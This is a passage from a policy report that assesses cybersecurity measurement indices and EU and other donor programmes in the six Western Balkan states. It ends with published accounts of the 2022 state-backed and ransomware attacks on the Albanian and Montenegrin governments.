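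The remaining three cases went less well or had no clear result. One government CERT had some of the strongest technical staff DCAF met in the region, but its parent institution gave priority to new online services, and by December 2020 the CERT still did not formally exist. A national CERT endorsed its plan but never fully carried it out, because the government was reorganising who was responsible for cybersecurity. The last team was active but very small. DCAF mostly advised it on recruiting and keeping staff, and it was too early to see any effect.

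Sekuloski acknowledges the method's limits. DCAF had too little money for long individual support. Leaving the plan in the CERT's hands made progress more likely to last but also made failure more likely, since DCAF could not control what happened. Exchanges between teams worked less well when their skills or mandates differed greatly. But Sekuloski sees a serious advantage in DCAF's background in governance reform, which led it to start with the politics around a CERT instead of its equipment. Three of the five cases support that view, because the obstacle was a reorganisation, an uninterested management or a hiring problem, none of which a technical score would have shown.

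The evidence that teams improved is weaker. It consists of their progress in the associations TF-CSIRT and FIRST and what DCAF calls anecdotal evidence from their partners. DCAF was also judging its own work. Both associations judge applicants by SIM3, so a CERT can meet DCAF's test of international visibility partly by improving its documents.

### How the country scores work

Oxford's Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model comes closest to measuring readiness by asking people what happens in practice. It divides a country's capacity into five dimensions: policy and strategy, culture and society, knowledge and skills, law and regulation, and standards and technology. Reviewers hold group discussions with officials, police, companies, academics and others, and check what they hear against documents. They then place each aspect at one of five stages (start-up, formative, established, strategic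 or dynamic) and recommend next steps. According to *Cybersecurity Capacity Review Republic of Serbia 2019* (Herman and Ávila, 2020), two World Bank researchers led the work in Serbia, and members of the Oxford centre's technical board reviewed it. The topics included the market for security products and whether people who find a vulnerability have a proper way to report it.

A discussion can reveal that nobody enforces a law, which a reviewer would not learn from reading the law alone. But a review takes a visit, a long report and several rounds of checking, so countries rarely repeat it and the findings become dated. Serbia's describes the country as it was before NIS2 existed. A review assigns a stage to each of many separate aspects, which helps with planning but makes countries hard to rank.

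The ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index covers nearly every country and makes them easy to compare. For the *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), each government could appoint an official to answer 83 questions (one unscored) with yes, partial or no. The official had to attach evidence, such as a link, document or photograph. ITU staff checked the answers and sent them back for approval. Of the 194 countries, 172 appointed an official, and the ITU did its own desk research where it received no answers.

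The questions fall under five headings worth 20 points each: law, technical measures, organisation, capacity development and cooperation. The ITU weighted the questions within each heading by averaging the recommendations of about 140 experts, and did not tell governments the weights while they filled in the form. It then added up the weighted answers, so a country can make up for a weak area with a strong one. A country needs at least 95 points for Tier 1, 85 for Tier 2, 55 for Tier 3 and 20 for Tier 4. The ITU replaced its old ranking with these tiers because many scores were too close to rank, given the likely errors.

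The ITU states that it does not measure the quality or impact of what countries do. It also found that many countries had joined international cybersecurity agreements, or were joining them, without the government's contact official knowing. These agreements count towards a country's score once the ITU finds them, but they are unlikely to help much during an attack if that official does not know about them.

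Estonia's National Cyber Security Index, run by the e-Governance Academy, has 49 indicators in 12 areas, according to SecureWorld's *Top Countries in Cybersecurity* (2026). Each indicator has a fixed number of points and a list of acceptable evidence, and the website links to the evidence for each score so that anyone can check it. For example, a country earns three points for having a CERT with nationwide responsibilities, which it can prove with a law or an official website. National Cyber Security Index's *Albania* (2026) shows that Albania earned these points with an article of its 2024 cybersecurity law that gives the role to the national cybersecurity authority. The points don't depend on the size of the team or the hours it works.

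Some of the Estonian indicators do require activity. For example, a country must publish threat reports at least once a year, and a single guest lecture does not count as teaching online safety in schools. Governments can also submit new evidence at any time, which keeps the index more current than the ITU's. The ITU is collecting data for its next edition until December 2026 and tentatively plans to publish it in late 2027, according to its *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026). Until then, its tiers are based on answers from 2023 and 2024, which predate most of the AI-assisted attacks on record.

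### Where the Western Balkan scores disagree

The table sets the ITU's 2024 tiers beside two sets of Estonian scores. The first set comes from a single undated list, so readers can compare all six states. The second gives newer scores for Albania and North Macedonia.

| State | ITU tier, 2024 | National Cyber Security Index, undated list | Newer Estonian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 2 | 85.00 | 98.33 (August 2026) |
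| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 4 | 33.33 | – |
| Kosovo | Absent | 40.00 | – |
| Montenegro | 3 | 64.17 | – |
| North Macedonia | 3 | 66.67 | 84.17 (February 2026) |
| Serbia | 1 | 72.50 | – |

Both indices place Bosnia and Herzegovina far behind, with nearly identical scores. The Internet Society's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* page gives the ITU score as 33.61. The indices rank the leading countries differently. The ITU puts Serbia above Albania, in the same tier as Germany and the United States, while the Estonian index has Albania 12.5 points ahead of Serbia. Albania has since risen to first place in the world on the Estonian index.

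Montenegro and North Macedonia look alike on both measures, but the similarity means little on the ITU's because its Tier 3 covers scores from 55 to 85. That tier includes New Zealand, Latvia and Ukraine along with Vanuatu. Few security specialists would rank Ukraine's defenders, after years of Russian attacks, below those of Pakistan or Tanzania, which are both in Tier 1.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from who supplies the evidence. Government officials supplied it for six of the seven updates listed for Albania, four of them in 2026. For North Macedonia, the site lists three updates, all from public data collection (National Cyber Security Index's *North Macedonia* (2026)). An official who knows where every regulation is can find evidence that earns points and that an outside researcher would miss. Albania may also have done more, and the index provides no way to separate the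 two explanations.

The Estonian list makes its security scores more useful by also showing how digital each country is and the gap between the two. Albania's security score is 22.66 points above its digital level and Montenegro's is 3.32 above, but Bosnia and Herzegovina's is 19.92 below. A country that has put its services online faster than it has protected them is arguably at greater risk than one with the same security score but few systems to attack.

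Governments take these results seriously. UNDP's *Cybersecurity as the Foundation of Digital Development* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the director of Serbia's government IT office described reaching Tier 1 as a "historic success". The ITU is pleased that countries write its measures into their national plans. This attention to scores helps when a minister needs a reason to pass an overdue law, but it also encourages governments to spend on measures that earn points rather than on those that earn none, such as a night rota.

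### Do higher scores go with less harm?

Albania and Montenegro offer a test of the scores, because attackers badly disrupted both governments in 2022 and both had been scored beforehand. In the last ITU edition before the attack, Albania scored 64.32 out of 100 (Albanian Times, *Albania rises 23 spots in Global Cybersecurity Ranking*), a middling result that gave no particular warning. Montenegro held a respectable-looking 71st place out of 193 in the ITU's 2017 ranking, according to its national strategy for 2018 to 2021 (Government of Montenegro).

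The Estonian index was a better guide. In the National Cyber Security Index (2021) entry for Montenegro, dated nine months before the attack, the points add up to 27 out of 77, or 35%. The country scored 8 out of 9 for electronic identity and signatures and had full marks for data protection. It scored zero for protecting essential services, for analysing threats and for managing a cyber crisis. The index had found no crisis plan and no national exercise in the previous three years. Montenegro still received all the points available for having a national CERT.

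Anyone who read past the total score would have seen a government that had moved its services online without preparing for their loss. This counts in favour of the individual indicators in such indices, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the entry names only an intern at the e-Governance Academy as a contributor, and a zero means that nobody supplied public evidence, so Montenegro may have had plans it did not publish. Second, Montenegro was not the weakest in the region on paper. Three days later, the index gave Bosnia and Herzegovina 0 out of 7 for cybersecurity policy, compared with Montenegro's 4.

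No index could have predicted which government would be hit, because attackers choose victims for reasons unrelated to a country's laws. A fair test would compare countries that had different scores but faced similar attacks, which isn't possible with only two victims and no comparison group.

Researchers at the Oxford centre, including Sadie Creese, William Dutton and Patricia Esteve-González, compared 73 countries in a larger 2021 study, using field research on their cybersecurity capacity. They concluded that greater capacity brings benefits even after allowing for other differences between countries, the most important of which are wealth and internet use. Rich countries can afford both a CERT and newer computers, so they might suffer fewer infections even if the CERT achieved nothing. Heavy internet use gives criminals more to attack, but it also gives users more practice in avoiding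 them.

The controls make the finding more believable, but they don't establish causation. Well-governed countries probably build better CERTs and also patch their systems sooner, and good government is hard to capture in a few variables. Harm is also hard to count, because a better CERT hears about more incidents. An attack can also prompt a country to build capacity. Albania's ITU score rose from 64.32 to 86.51 as the government strengthened its defences in response to the 2022 attack. A comparison of countries in 2024 would show Albania with high capacity and a recent disaster, which would make capacity look useless or even harmful.

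Changes in scores over time are also hard to interpret. The average country's ITU score rose by 27% between the 2020 and 2024 editions, but the ITU also noted growing reports of ransomware against government services. The new laws and teams might have prevented worse attacks, or they might have made little difference. The Oxford work suggests that capacity helps on average across many countries, but a donor cannot use it to predict how much damage would be prevented by moving one Balkan state up a tier.

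### Measuring readiness for AI

The Oxford centre has also started to measure how well countries are prepared for AI, through its AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric for Nations. A working paper from that project, *The Impact of AI on National Cybersecurity Capacity*, draws on consultations with experts and covers both the risks from adversaries who use AI and those that a country creates by adopting AI itself. Including the second group is useful because a ministry that gives an AI assistant access to its files also gives an intruder a new way to reach them. A small state could pass every test of its laws and CERT without knowing which ministries had done this.

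The centre's announcement of the paper does not name any country that has been scored. Even a finished metric will have the same problem as the older ones if it mainly records whether a government has an AI strategy or a responsible office. Because attackers are faster, it is more important to measure time: how many minutes pass before a person looks at a serious alert, how many days a ministry takes to install an urgent patch, and how many months of network records it keeps. A government can collect all three figures itself. A donor could check the first by paying a testing firm to set off an alarm on a Saturday night and timing the response.

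## What have donor programmes delivered in the Western Balkans?

Donors have helped the six Western Balkan governments write new cybersecurity laws, open monitoring centres and train more than a thousand people. A few institutions probably work better as a result. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the attacks or damage this help prevented, and most of the reported results come from the organisations that ran the programmes.

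### Donors before 2023

Foreign donors had been helping for more than a decade before the EU started its main programme. Barbero and Berglund mapped the donors for DCAF in 2021 in *Cybersecurity Capacity Building and Donor Coordination in the Western Balkans*, and described "parallel capacity universes". The EU and the Council of Europe had trained police, prosecutors and judges in successive projects since 2010. American experts worked on Montenegro's networks, the World Bank paid for the Oxford reviews with Korean money, and the OSCE, a security organisation that includes all the region's states except Kosovo, advised on strategies.

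Several donors worked on national CERTs. In 2011 Carnegie Mellon University, with US State Department money, ran workshops that helped Albania establish an incident response agency. ITU experts studied what a national CERT would need in Montenegro and Serbia in 2010, in North Macedonia in 2014, in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2017 and 2018, and in Albania in 2018, seven years after the American workshops on much the same subject. French agencies worked on CERTs in North Macedonia and Kosovo between 2014 and 2016.

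DCAF also worked with officials on cybersecurity policy in four of the six states as part of its British-funded project with the region's CERTs. A smaller, Dutch-funded DCAF project in Serbia gave a formal structure to the Petnica Group, a circle of officials, regulators, companies and academics who had been meeting to discuss cybersecurity.

In January 2020 the EU announced a larger project, worth €8 million and covering all six states, to start in 2021 and last six years. By August it had cancelled the tender, citing a reassessment of the project's scope and how to run it. A replacement with a similar name began in March 2023, after the 2022 cyberattacks on the Albanian and Montenegrin governments. The region lost about two years, though a project that started in 2021 might not have been far enough along to help either government.

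### Cyber Balkans

The replacement, Cyber Balkans, had a budget of €5 million and ran from 1 March 2023 to 28 February 2026, according to CILC's *EU Support to Western Balkans Cybersecurity Capacity Building*. Estonia's e-Governance Academy led the work. CILC, a Dutch centre for legal cooperation, handled the legal part, and the other partners included the Czech cybersecurity agency and the national CERTs of Latvia and Slovenia. Spread evenly, the budget comes to about €278,000 per state per year. That would pay about €46,000 each to six analysts, roughly the number needed to staff one seat in a security operations centre day and night.

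The EU project's planners knew that the main obstacles were political. Cybil Portal's *EU Support to Western Balkans Cybersecurity Capacity Building* reports that most leaders in the region acknowledged the importance of cybersecurity and four of the six states had a current strategy, but governments had often failed to write action plans or to give the responsible authorities enough money and power. Caps on public-sector pay made it hard to hire specialists. The project's four components covered governance and awareness, law, crisis management, and the skills and equipment of CERTs, but none of them could raise the pay caps.

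The legal component produced the most tangible results. Sekuloski, in *Securing the digital future of the Western Balkans*, reports that the academy and CILC supported more than 30 laws and by-laws bringing NIS2 into national law in Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. Sekuloski also wrote DCAF's account of the five Balkan CERTs and is now a senior expert at the academy. CILC's whole share of the budget was €538,424, so each text cost less than €18,000, even though CILC's lawyers also ran workshops on EU and international law. This is cheap for technical assistance, but whether it was good value depends on what the new regulators do with the laws.

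To enforce NIS2, an authority needs staff to decide which organisations the law covers, collect their incident reports, inspect them and penalise those that ignore it. Vanchoski (2026), in *Cybersecurity Governance under Constraint*, a paper on Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia from a DCAF programme for young professionals, warns that small administrations could comply on paper without effective enforcement unless they phase the duties in. A new law can even make things worse for a while if the staff who used to investigate incidents now process notifications instead.

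Sekuloski also reports that more than 1,000 people from the region have taken tailored or internationally certified courses through the academy's EU projects since 2023. It is unclear whether that figure counts people or attendances. If it counts people, the average is about 170 per state, which would be a large share of any small country's public-sector specialists. If an analyst who took five courses is counted five times, the number of people is much lower. This is a real possibility, since Vanchoski describes the same few experts going to every international event.

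The e-Governance Academy gave the national CERTs of Albania and Serbia access to an online platform where staff can practise, and it gave local groups grants for awareness work. One grant in North Macedonia paid for a scheme that trained more than 40 teachers, by the academy's count.

The largest event was Western Balkan Cyber Connect, a regional exercise held in Tallinn in 2025. More than sixty specialists from the region spent a day on training and then three days defending simulated networks against live attackers, according to the e-Governance Academy. An exercise like this tests things that a course can't, such as whether different teams share their findings under pressure. It also lets an analyst from Skopje meet the person in Tirana they would call in a real emergency. But at about ten people per state, it reached only the core of each country's defenders.

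### The Rapid Response projects

After the 2022 attacks, the EU funded a second, faster kind of help for Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia, the region's three NATO members, through two projects that bought tools and filled urgent gaps. The first ran from August 2022 to July 2024 and the second from April 2024 to September 2025, according to e-Governance Academy's *Key highlights of Cybersecurity Rapid Response 2.0*.

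Albania's cybersecurity authority and government IT agency received software worth €155,500. e-Governance Academy's *Building cyber resilience in Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia* names three of the products. Acunetix checks websites for vulnerabilities, GreyNoise helps analysts tell targeted probing from the constant background scanning of the internet, and Luminar collects intelligence about attackers. All three suit a small team because they reduce how much people have to review.

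In Montenegro the project supported a security operations centre for government networks, which opened in October 2024. Before that, one ministry might never have learned of an incident in another. The academy credits the centre with detecting attacks in real time and coordinating the response across ministries. It does not give the number of analysts, their hours or the number of incidents they have found, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone would see an alert outside office hours.

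North Macedonia's share went mostly to elections. The academy supplied tools and licences, trained their users, assessed the security of the election systems and placed junior specialists in the state election body. According to the academy, all the participants at a workshop in April 2025 acknowledged the risks it had identified. The project closed in September, a month before the local elections. The academy's account does not cover what the authorities fixed before the vote.

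The second project held fourteen trainings, workshops and exercises across the three countries and paid for additional staff in the Montenegrin and North Macedonian teams. The staffing was probably some of the most useful spending in the package because the teams lacked people, but somebody else now has to pay the added staff.

The academy's expert Alex Ashby described the result in Albania as "measurable and rapid improvement in cybersecurity" but gave no measurement. According to more specific statements, simulations there exposed gaps in communication between institutions, and the trainers responded by standardising how those institutions report to one another. This changed how officials work, if they kept it up after the trainers left.

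### The centre in Podgorica

France and Slovenia, with Montenegro, set up the Western Balkans Cyber Capacity Centre (WB3C) in Podgorica's science and technology park as a permanent alternative to visiting trainers. *Knowledge as Armour* (Pengili, 2026) dates the start of its work to late 2023, and its official inauguration was on 9 December 2024. Montenegro signed an agreement in 2026 to host the headquarters. Ministers quoted in MINA's *WB3C to become first international organization headquartered in Montenegro* (2026) saw the agreement as good for the country's standing as well as its security.

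The centre trains civil servants, CERT staff, police, prosecutors and diplomats from all six states. Cybil Portal's *Western Balkans Cyber Capacity Centre (WB3C)* lists more than 30 weeks of courses planned for 2025. The centre also runs a one-year digital forensics course for police investigators with the University of Technology of Troyes, which leads to a recognised qualification. The portal's entry does not give the number of people trained, and weeks of planned teaching are a poor substitute for that figure.

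The centre trains local trainers, who then teach their colleagues. This teaching should continue after any single project ends, provided that the trainers stay in public service. A local venue also saves money. Other organisations already use the building. DCAF and the Regional School of Public Administration (ReSPA) held a two-day course on security standards there in March 2026 (ReSPA, *Strengthening Cybersecurity Capacity Across the Western Balkans*, 2026). In April, police from all six states attended a four-day workshop there on investigating the dark web, run under a joint project of the EU and the Council of Europe (Council of Europe, *Strengthening Dark Web and Open-Source Intelligence (OSINT) investigative capacities*). Albania's state police helped to organise the workshop, which is a small but encouraging sign because most recipients only attend.

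### What each country now has

**Albania**'s National Cyber Security Authority both regulates organisations and handles incidents. The country has a strategy that runs to 2030 and an action plan for 2025 to 2027. Vanchoski sees the clear lines of authority as an advantage, and the dependence on a small pool of specialists, who still need outside help, as a weakness. The authority's director, Igli Tafa, told the academy that Albanian institutions were "no longer reactive only".

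**Montenegro** has the government SOC, a national CERT and a directorate in the Ministry of Public Administration that coordinates policy. After the 2022 crisis, it passed an information security law modelled on NIS2. Expertise is weakest outside government offices, and Vanchoski reports that the administration is too small to keep specialists for energy, transport and telecommunications. The new SOC monitors government systems, so detecting an attack on the power grid would depend on the grid operator's own staff.

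**North Macedonia** has a national CERT, a national cybersecurity council and a newer monitoring centre similar to Montenegro's. Its law based on NIS2 came into force on 1 January 2026. Responsibilities remain scattered across ministries, according to Vanchoski, and the budget is small for what the national strategy aims to do.

**Serbia** was not part of the Rapid Response projects but took part in Cyber Balkans. It has a national CERT and a separate team in the government IT office. Pengili reports that its 2025 Information Security Act covers more organisations, sets stricter risk assessment rules and, like NIS2, distinguishes "essential" from "important" operators. Serbia has also set up a cyber diplomacy unit.

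**Kosovo** has received help with its CERT from French agencies and with policy and law from the UN Development Programme. Its disputed status has kept it out of some schemes, including an OSCE project on trust between states that covered the other five Western Balkan countries. Pengili finds that Kosovo's legislation is improving and that working groups of officials and companies share information about critical infrastructure. Sekuloski does not name Kosovo among the states where the academy and CILC supported the 30-odd laws.

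Bosnia and Herzegovina does not appear to have a working state-level CERT, a national strategy or a national cybersecurity framework (Milanković, 2026). In 2018 the ITU finished a study of what such a CERT would need, so at least in this case the problem was not a lack of advice. Donors still train Bosnian specialists, but an analyst who returns from training in Tallinn has no national office to report to, and a foreign CERT has no obvious place to send an urgent warning.

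### Outputs, outcomes and the missing impact

The table sorts the main reported results. Only two of them are outcomes.

| Reported result | Kind | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Support for more than 30 laws and by-laws | Output | Sekuloski, for the implementer |
| NIS2-based laws adopted in Serbia, Montenegro and North Macedonia | Outcome, but the project's share is unknown | Pengili, an outside researcher |
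| More than 1,000 people trained | Output | Sekuloski, for the implementer |
| Fourteen Rapid Response events; €155,500 of software for Albania | Output | e-Governance Academy, the implementer |
| Government SOC opened in Montenegro | Output; detecting attacks with it would be an outcome | e-Governance Academy, the implementer, quoting Montenegrin officials |
| Permanent training centre in Podgorica | Output | Cybil Portal and MINA |
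| Some CERTs more active and better known abroad | Outcome | DCAF, the implementer |
| Attacks prevented or damage reduced | Impact | Nobody |

The officials whom the academy quotes also have an interest in presenting the project as a success. Recipients seldom criticise a donor in the donor's own publicity, especially when the next phase of the project is under discussion. Their remarks are still some evidence of what the project achieved. Dušan Polović, a senior official in Montenegro's Ministry of Public Administration, said the most important outcome was that the country no longer felt isolated. An official who was only being polite would more likely have thanked the EU for the equipment.

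Albania's rise to first place on the Estonian index is not independent confirmation either, because the e-Governance Academy compiles the index and also runs the EU projects in Albania. It chose the indicators and helped the country to meet some of them.

No independent evaluation or EU audit of Cyber Balkans or Rapid Response appears to be public. The region had the same problem in 2021, when Barbero and Berglund wrote that the lack of published evaluations, and even of reports on what projects had done, was a significant obstacle to planning new projects. They exempted the Council of Europe from this criticism.

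Vanchoski mentions a 2021 EU evaluation which found that contact between the region's CERTs had led to faster detection and containment of incidents, especially in the public sector. If that is right, it is the most valuable finding, because AI has made attackers faster. But it would be rash to rely on it much, because Vanchoski gives no figures, the evaluation is not among the EU documents in the paper's reference list, and it predates the 2022 attacks and both of the academy's projects.

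The European Commission's annual enlargement reports are the nearest thing to a regular outside review. In the latest, from 4 November 2026, the Commission judged that Montenegro and Albania had made strong progress while the other states in the region had stagnated (European Western Balkans, *Montenegro and Albania make strong progress, while others stagnate*, 2026). That judgement covers 33 negotiating chapters, and cybersecurity is a small part of them. North Macedonia had the same Rapid Response help as the two leaders and still stagnated overall, so the ranking reflects accession politics far more than the quality of each country's CERT. The Commission also paid for programmes in the countries it is judging, although it has little reason to flatter them.

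Counting attacks would not settle whether donor programmes have worked. In July 2025 the Regional Cooperation Council (RCC), an intergovernmental organisation in south-eastern Europe, announced that cyber incidents in the Western Balkans had risen by 40% in a year and ransomware attacks by 200% in two years, but its *Western Balkans CyberPulse 2025 Conference Opens in Podgorica* (2025) gives no source for the figures. Those were the busiest years of EU assistance, but better reporting may explain part of the rise. Serious attacks are too rare to show a trend. Pengili counts 32 on critical infrastructure in the region since 2000, or about one per state every five years, so a three-year programme could have halved the rate without anyone being able to tell from the record.

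### Too many projects for too few people

Observers of the region disagree about whether donors' programmes interfere with each other. Barbero and Berglund looked for duplication but concluded that the main problem was a shortage of skilled people, political will and money. Vanchoski, writing five years later, argues that overlapping NATO and EU programmes can overwhelm the institutions they are meant to help.

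Donor projects can avoid duplicating each other and still overload the small teams they are meant to help. Two donors may offer different things, such as a forensics course and a workshop on crisis communication, but need the same four people to attend. A CERT with seven analysts that sent one of them to each of the 30 weeks of courses planned in Podgorica for 2025 would lose about two thirds of one analyst's working year, before counting the Tallinn exercise, the fourteen Rapid Response events, or NATO exercises such as Locked Shields. No CERT would send someone to all of the Podgorica courses, because many are for police or diplomats. But every donor also wants interviews for its assessment, comments on its drafts and a senior person at its closing ceremony, and a map of projects would not show these demands as duplication.

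Donors have so far coordinated by sharing information. They met in Podgorica on 2 and 3 July 2025, alongside a regional conference, according to the Council of Europe's *CyberSEE facilitates participation at the Western Balkans CyberPulse 2025*. There the RCC, the European Commission and IISG, a regional initiative on internal security, were due to launch a database of each country's cybersecurity needs, meant to help donors avoid duplicating work. Pengili describes a GFCE team that was also working on a needs database for the six states in 2025. This may be the same database. If it isn't, the two projects overlap.

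A database of needs can stop two donors from buying the same software, but only the recipient can reduce the total demand on its CERT's time, by turning down some projects. Vanchoski recommends that governments set up one office to coordinate donors, check whether they have the staff for a project before accepting it, and prefer a few long programmes to many short ones. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because a ministry in a country that hopes to join the EU will be reluctant to turn down an EU project, and the official who would have to refuse it is often the one who gets the study visit.

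Cooperation among the six states is still at an early stage. Fifteen years of donor-funded regional workshops had evidently not produced a standing forum by 3 December 2026, when the states' representatives met in Vienna for the first regional meeting of a cybersecurity working group. Agron Sojati, who heads the IISG secretariat, said beforehand that the aim was to turn mostly occasional technical contacts into regular cooperation (Federalna's *Zemlje Zapadnog Balkana u Beču o zajedničkom odgovoru na cyber prijetnje* (2026)). The IISG is becoming a Western Balkans Security Governance Hub within the RCC.

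### The people who leave

Donor programmes in the region train people whom public institutions struggle to keep. Sekuloski attributes this to the gap between public and private pay, stressful work, and what he calls an enormous brain drain on top of general depopulation. Vanchoski reports high turnover in the national CERTs of Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia, with staff leaving for private companies and international organisations. The moves to international organisations are awkward for donors because some of those organisations run the projects.

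Governments in the region struggle to hire and keep information and communication technology graduates, and training more of them won't fix that by itself. The shortage does not seem to start in the universities. According to the RCC, 7% of the region's graduates studied the subject, compared with an EU average of 4.5%.

Nobody publishes turnover rates for these teams, but even moderate turnover would undo much of the training. If a fifth of a programme's trainees left public service each year, only about half would remain after three years. Their replacements would need the same introductory courses, which may be one reason the region keeps receiving them. Turnover could also explain why Albania was still studying how to set up a national CERT in 2018.

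A country can still benefit from trained staff who leave government. An analyst who moves from a ministry to a bank or telecommunications company in the same city still defends services that citizens depend on, and may help former colleagues who call. Emigration is a greater loss, though people who leave can work remotely or come back. Training programmes could easily tell the two apart by asking former trainees every year where they work. This would cost very little, and donors would learn more from it than from counting certificates.

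Vanchoski proposes pay supplements, clearer career paths, and state-funded training in return for a minimum period of service. Service bonds like this are common for pilots and military doctors. They keep people for a few years but may put off the best applicants, who have other offers. Polović argues for recognition, observing that younger colleagues who see their skills valued are more confident of building a career at home. Recognition probably helps a little, though employers also tend to emphasise it when they can't offer more money.

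### The next round

Retention finally becomes an aim in the next programme, Cyber Balkans II. It will run for three years, again under the e-Governance Academy, with the partners from the first phase and a new Finnish partner, HAUS. Sekuloski lists its aims as alignment with EU law beyond NIS2, stronger networks of trust among local specialists, better incident handling and information sharing, and developing and retaining talent. The list does not include attackers' use of AI, although the 2025 conference in Podgorica had a panel on AI. Faster incident handling would still help against AI-enabled attacks.

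Two other streams of EU money start or grow at the same time. The Commission has promised more support for the Podgorica centre and has brought in ENISA, which until now has worked mainly for EU members. ENISA (2026) announced in its international strategy that it would support capacity building for Western Balkan candidates from 2026 under an agreement with the Commission. *Shared threats, shared resilience* (Bômont and Zorić, 2026) describes the agreement as lasting three years but does not give its value. Unlike other implementers, ENISA has staff who already work with the CERTs and regulators that apply NIS2 inside the EU. But the same small teams in the region will now have three EU-funded partners at once.

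Bômont and Zorić, who work at the EU's own security think tank, criticise how the EU prepares candidates, arguing that legal alignment does not guarantee preparedness and that even member states apply NIS2 unevenly. They also point out that training cannot get candidates into the network through which EU countries' CERTs exchange information, because EU law defines who may join. They propose building, within two to five years, a similar network that includes candidates. Montenegro hopes to join the EU by 2028, which may get it into the existing network sooner. Until either happens, a CERT in Podgorica that wants to know whether an intrusion has also reached Slovenia will have to ask through FIRST or call someone its staff met on a course.

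## How did Albania and Montenegro fare when they were attacked?

Both governments fared badly in 2022. Iranian state hackers spent 14 months inside Albanian government networks before they started wiping computers, and restoring the country's online services then took almost four weeks. Five weeks after that attack, ransomware disrupted Montenegro's government for at least about 20 days. Donors have since given both countries a lot of help, but there is too little public evidence to show that either would now catch an intruder sooner. The best-documented later attack, on Tirana's city government in June 2025, succeeded seven months after the national authority had told the city to update its software.

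### Fourteen months inside Albania's networks

The Albanian case is unusually well documented because two teams of investigators published their findings. *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), a joint advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, presents the FBI's findings. Microsoft (2022) led an investigation at the Albanian government's request and published details with its permission.

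The attackers got in around May 2021 through an unpatched government server that was accessible from the internet and ran SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability in 2019, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned about it in October 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Iranian Hackers Hid in Albanian Networks for Over a Year*.

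The attackers left hidden pages on the server, called web shells, that let them run commands from abroad. By July 2021 they had secured their access with a misconfigured account that had administrator rights. They then used a stolen account to search officials' mailboxes and create a new account, named to look like one the mail software uses to check itself, which they gave the right to open other people's mail. Microsoft found that this group stole email between October 2021 and January 2022, and that a second group did so from November 2021 to May 2022. The FBI saw between 3 and 20 gigabytes leave the mail server.

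In the last two months, the attackers came in through the VPN, which lets staff connect from outside, mostly with two stolen accounts. They scanned the network and collected more passwords.

Microsoft identified four Iranian groups in the attack on Albania. One broke in and stole email, another only stole email, a third probed the systems and a fourth carried out the destruction. The evidence that Iran was responsible is strong. The attackers worked from Iran, and their wiping program had the same licence key as one that Iranian hackers had used against a Middle Eastern energy company in 2019. Iran also had a motive, because Albania shelters about 3,000 people associated with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group that had planned a summit there for 23 and 24 July 2022, according to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*.

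### The attack itself, and a lucky typing error

The destruction began on Friday, 15 July 2022. The attackers had already gained control of the security software on government computers and disabled it. They logged in to a print server and used it to spread a program that encrypted files. When the defenders began to respond, the attackers switched to a wiper, which erases whole disks. For about eight hours, they used one server to connect to machine after machine.

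The defenders' most effective step was to disconnect everything. AKSHI, the government's IT agency, isolated all government systems as soon as it detected the wiping, according to Albanian slides published by the Council of Europe. The slides give the share of systems affected as 10%, and Microsoft's estimate was lower.

Much of the disruption that citizens noticed therefore probably came from the shutdown. It was surely the right decision, but almost four weeks passed before the Albanian government announced that 1,214 of the 1,225 services on its e-Albania portal were working again. Engineers were still repairing the rest, including the one for issuing diplomas. Meanwhile, the attackers, calling themselves Homeland Justice, embarrassed the government by running social media polls on which stolen documents to publish next, and then publishing them.

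Albania was also lucky. The encrypting program tried to run a script that would have stopped backup software and deleted the copies that Windows keeps for restoring files. Whoever wrote the script left out a backslash, so it never ran. It isn't public how much Albania's recovery depended on those copies.

### The September attack and the people who came to help

In September 2022 Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, the first time a cyber incident had led to such a step, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A second wave of attacks followed, which the FBI and CISA thought was probably retaliation. It blocked the border-control system at Tirana's airport on a Friday evening. When the system came back more than 24 hours later, land and sea crossings were still registering travellers in a separate record, according to Periskopi's *System Restored T IMS at Rinas Airport, remained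 24-hour blocked by cyberattack*. The attackers used similar methods and malicious software to those of July. Their second success within two months suggests that Albania had not yet closed every way in, although the FBI and CISA advisory does not explain how they entered the second time.

Albania received a lot of foreign help, but only after the damage was done, as is normal for emergency help. Microsoft's response team worked on the investigation and recovery, and the government hired Mandiant, according to the Middle East Institute. The FBI investigated separately.

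American military specialists arrived last, on what US Cyber Command calls a hunt-forward operation, in which a team travels to another country at its invitation and looks for intruders on its networks. Cyber National Mission Force's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023) describes the first such operation in Albania, which lasted three months. The Americans sat beside Albanian staff, searched only the networks that Albania had chosen, and then handed over technical findings. Hunt teams do not remove intruders, so the host has to do that with its own people. In return, the US learns what its adversaries are using before they use it on American networks. By March 2023 the force had made 44 such deployments to 22 countries, including Montenegro and North Macedonia.

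Three months of this help is very valuable to a small state, which could never hire such a team. AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, said the cooperation "made us feel safe". But the force did not publish what it found in Albania, so outsiders cannot tell whether any Iranian access had survived the clean-up or whether Albania acted on the findings.

### Montenegro, August 2022

The attack on Montenegro is much harder to reconstruct. Cuba, a ransomware gang with no known connection to the country of Cuba, said it had stolen files from Montenegro's parliament on 19 August. Wider disruption began around 20 August, according to an Associated Press story carried by softnews. It crippled the government's online information platforms and put banks and the water and electricity systems at high risk. The public administration minister, Maraš Dukaj, said 150 workstations in ten state institutions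 were infected, according to CEETV's *Montenegro still unable to recover from cyberattack* (2022).

That is not many computers for a government, but as in Albania, the defenders took much of the state offline themselves. Experts, including an FBI team, had advised ministries to disconnect as a precaution. The defence minister, Raško Konjević, said state services had been restricted for about 20 days, according to another copy of the agency's story, goprism's *NATO member Montenegro grapples with massive cyberattack it blames on Russia* (2022). Services were still restricted when he spoke, so the full disruption lasted longer.

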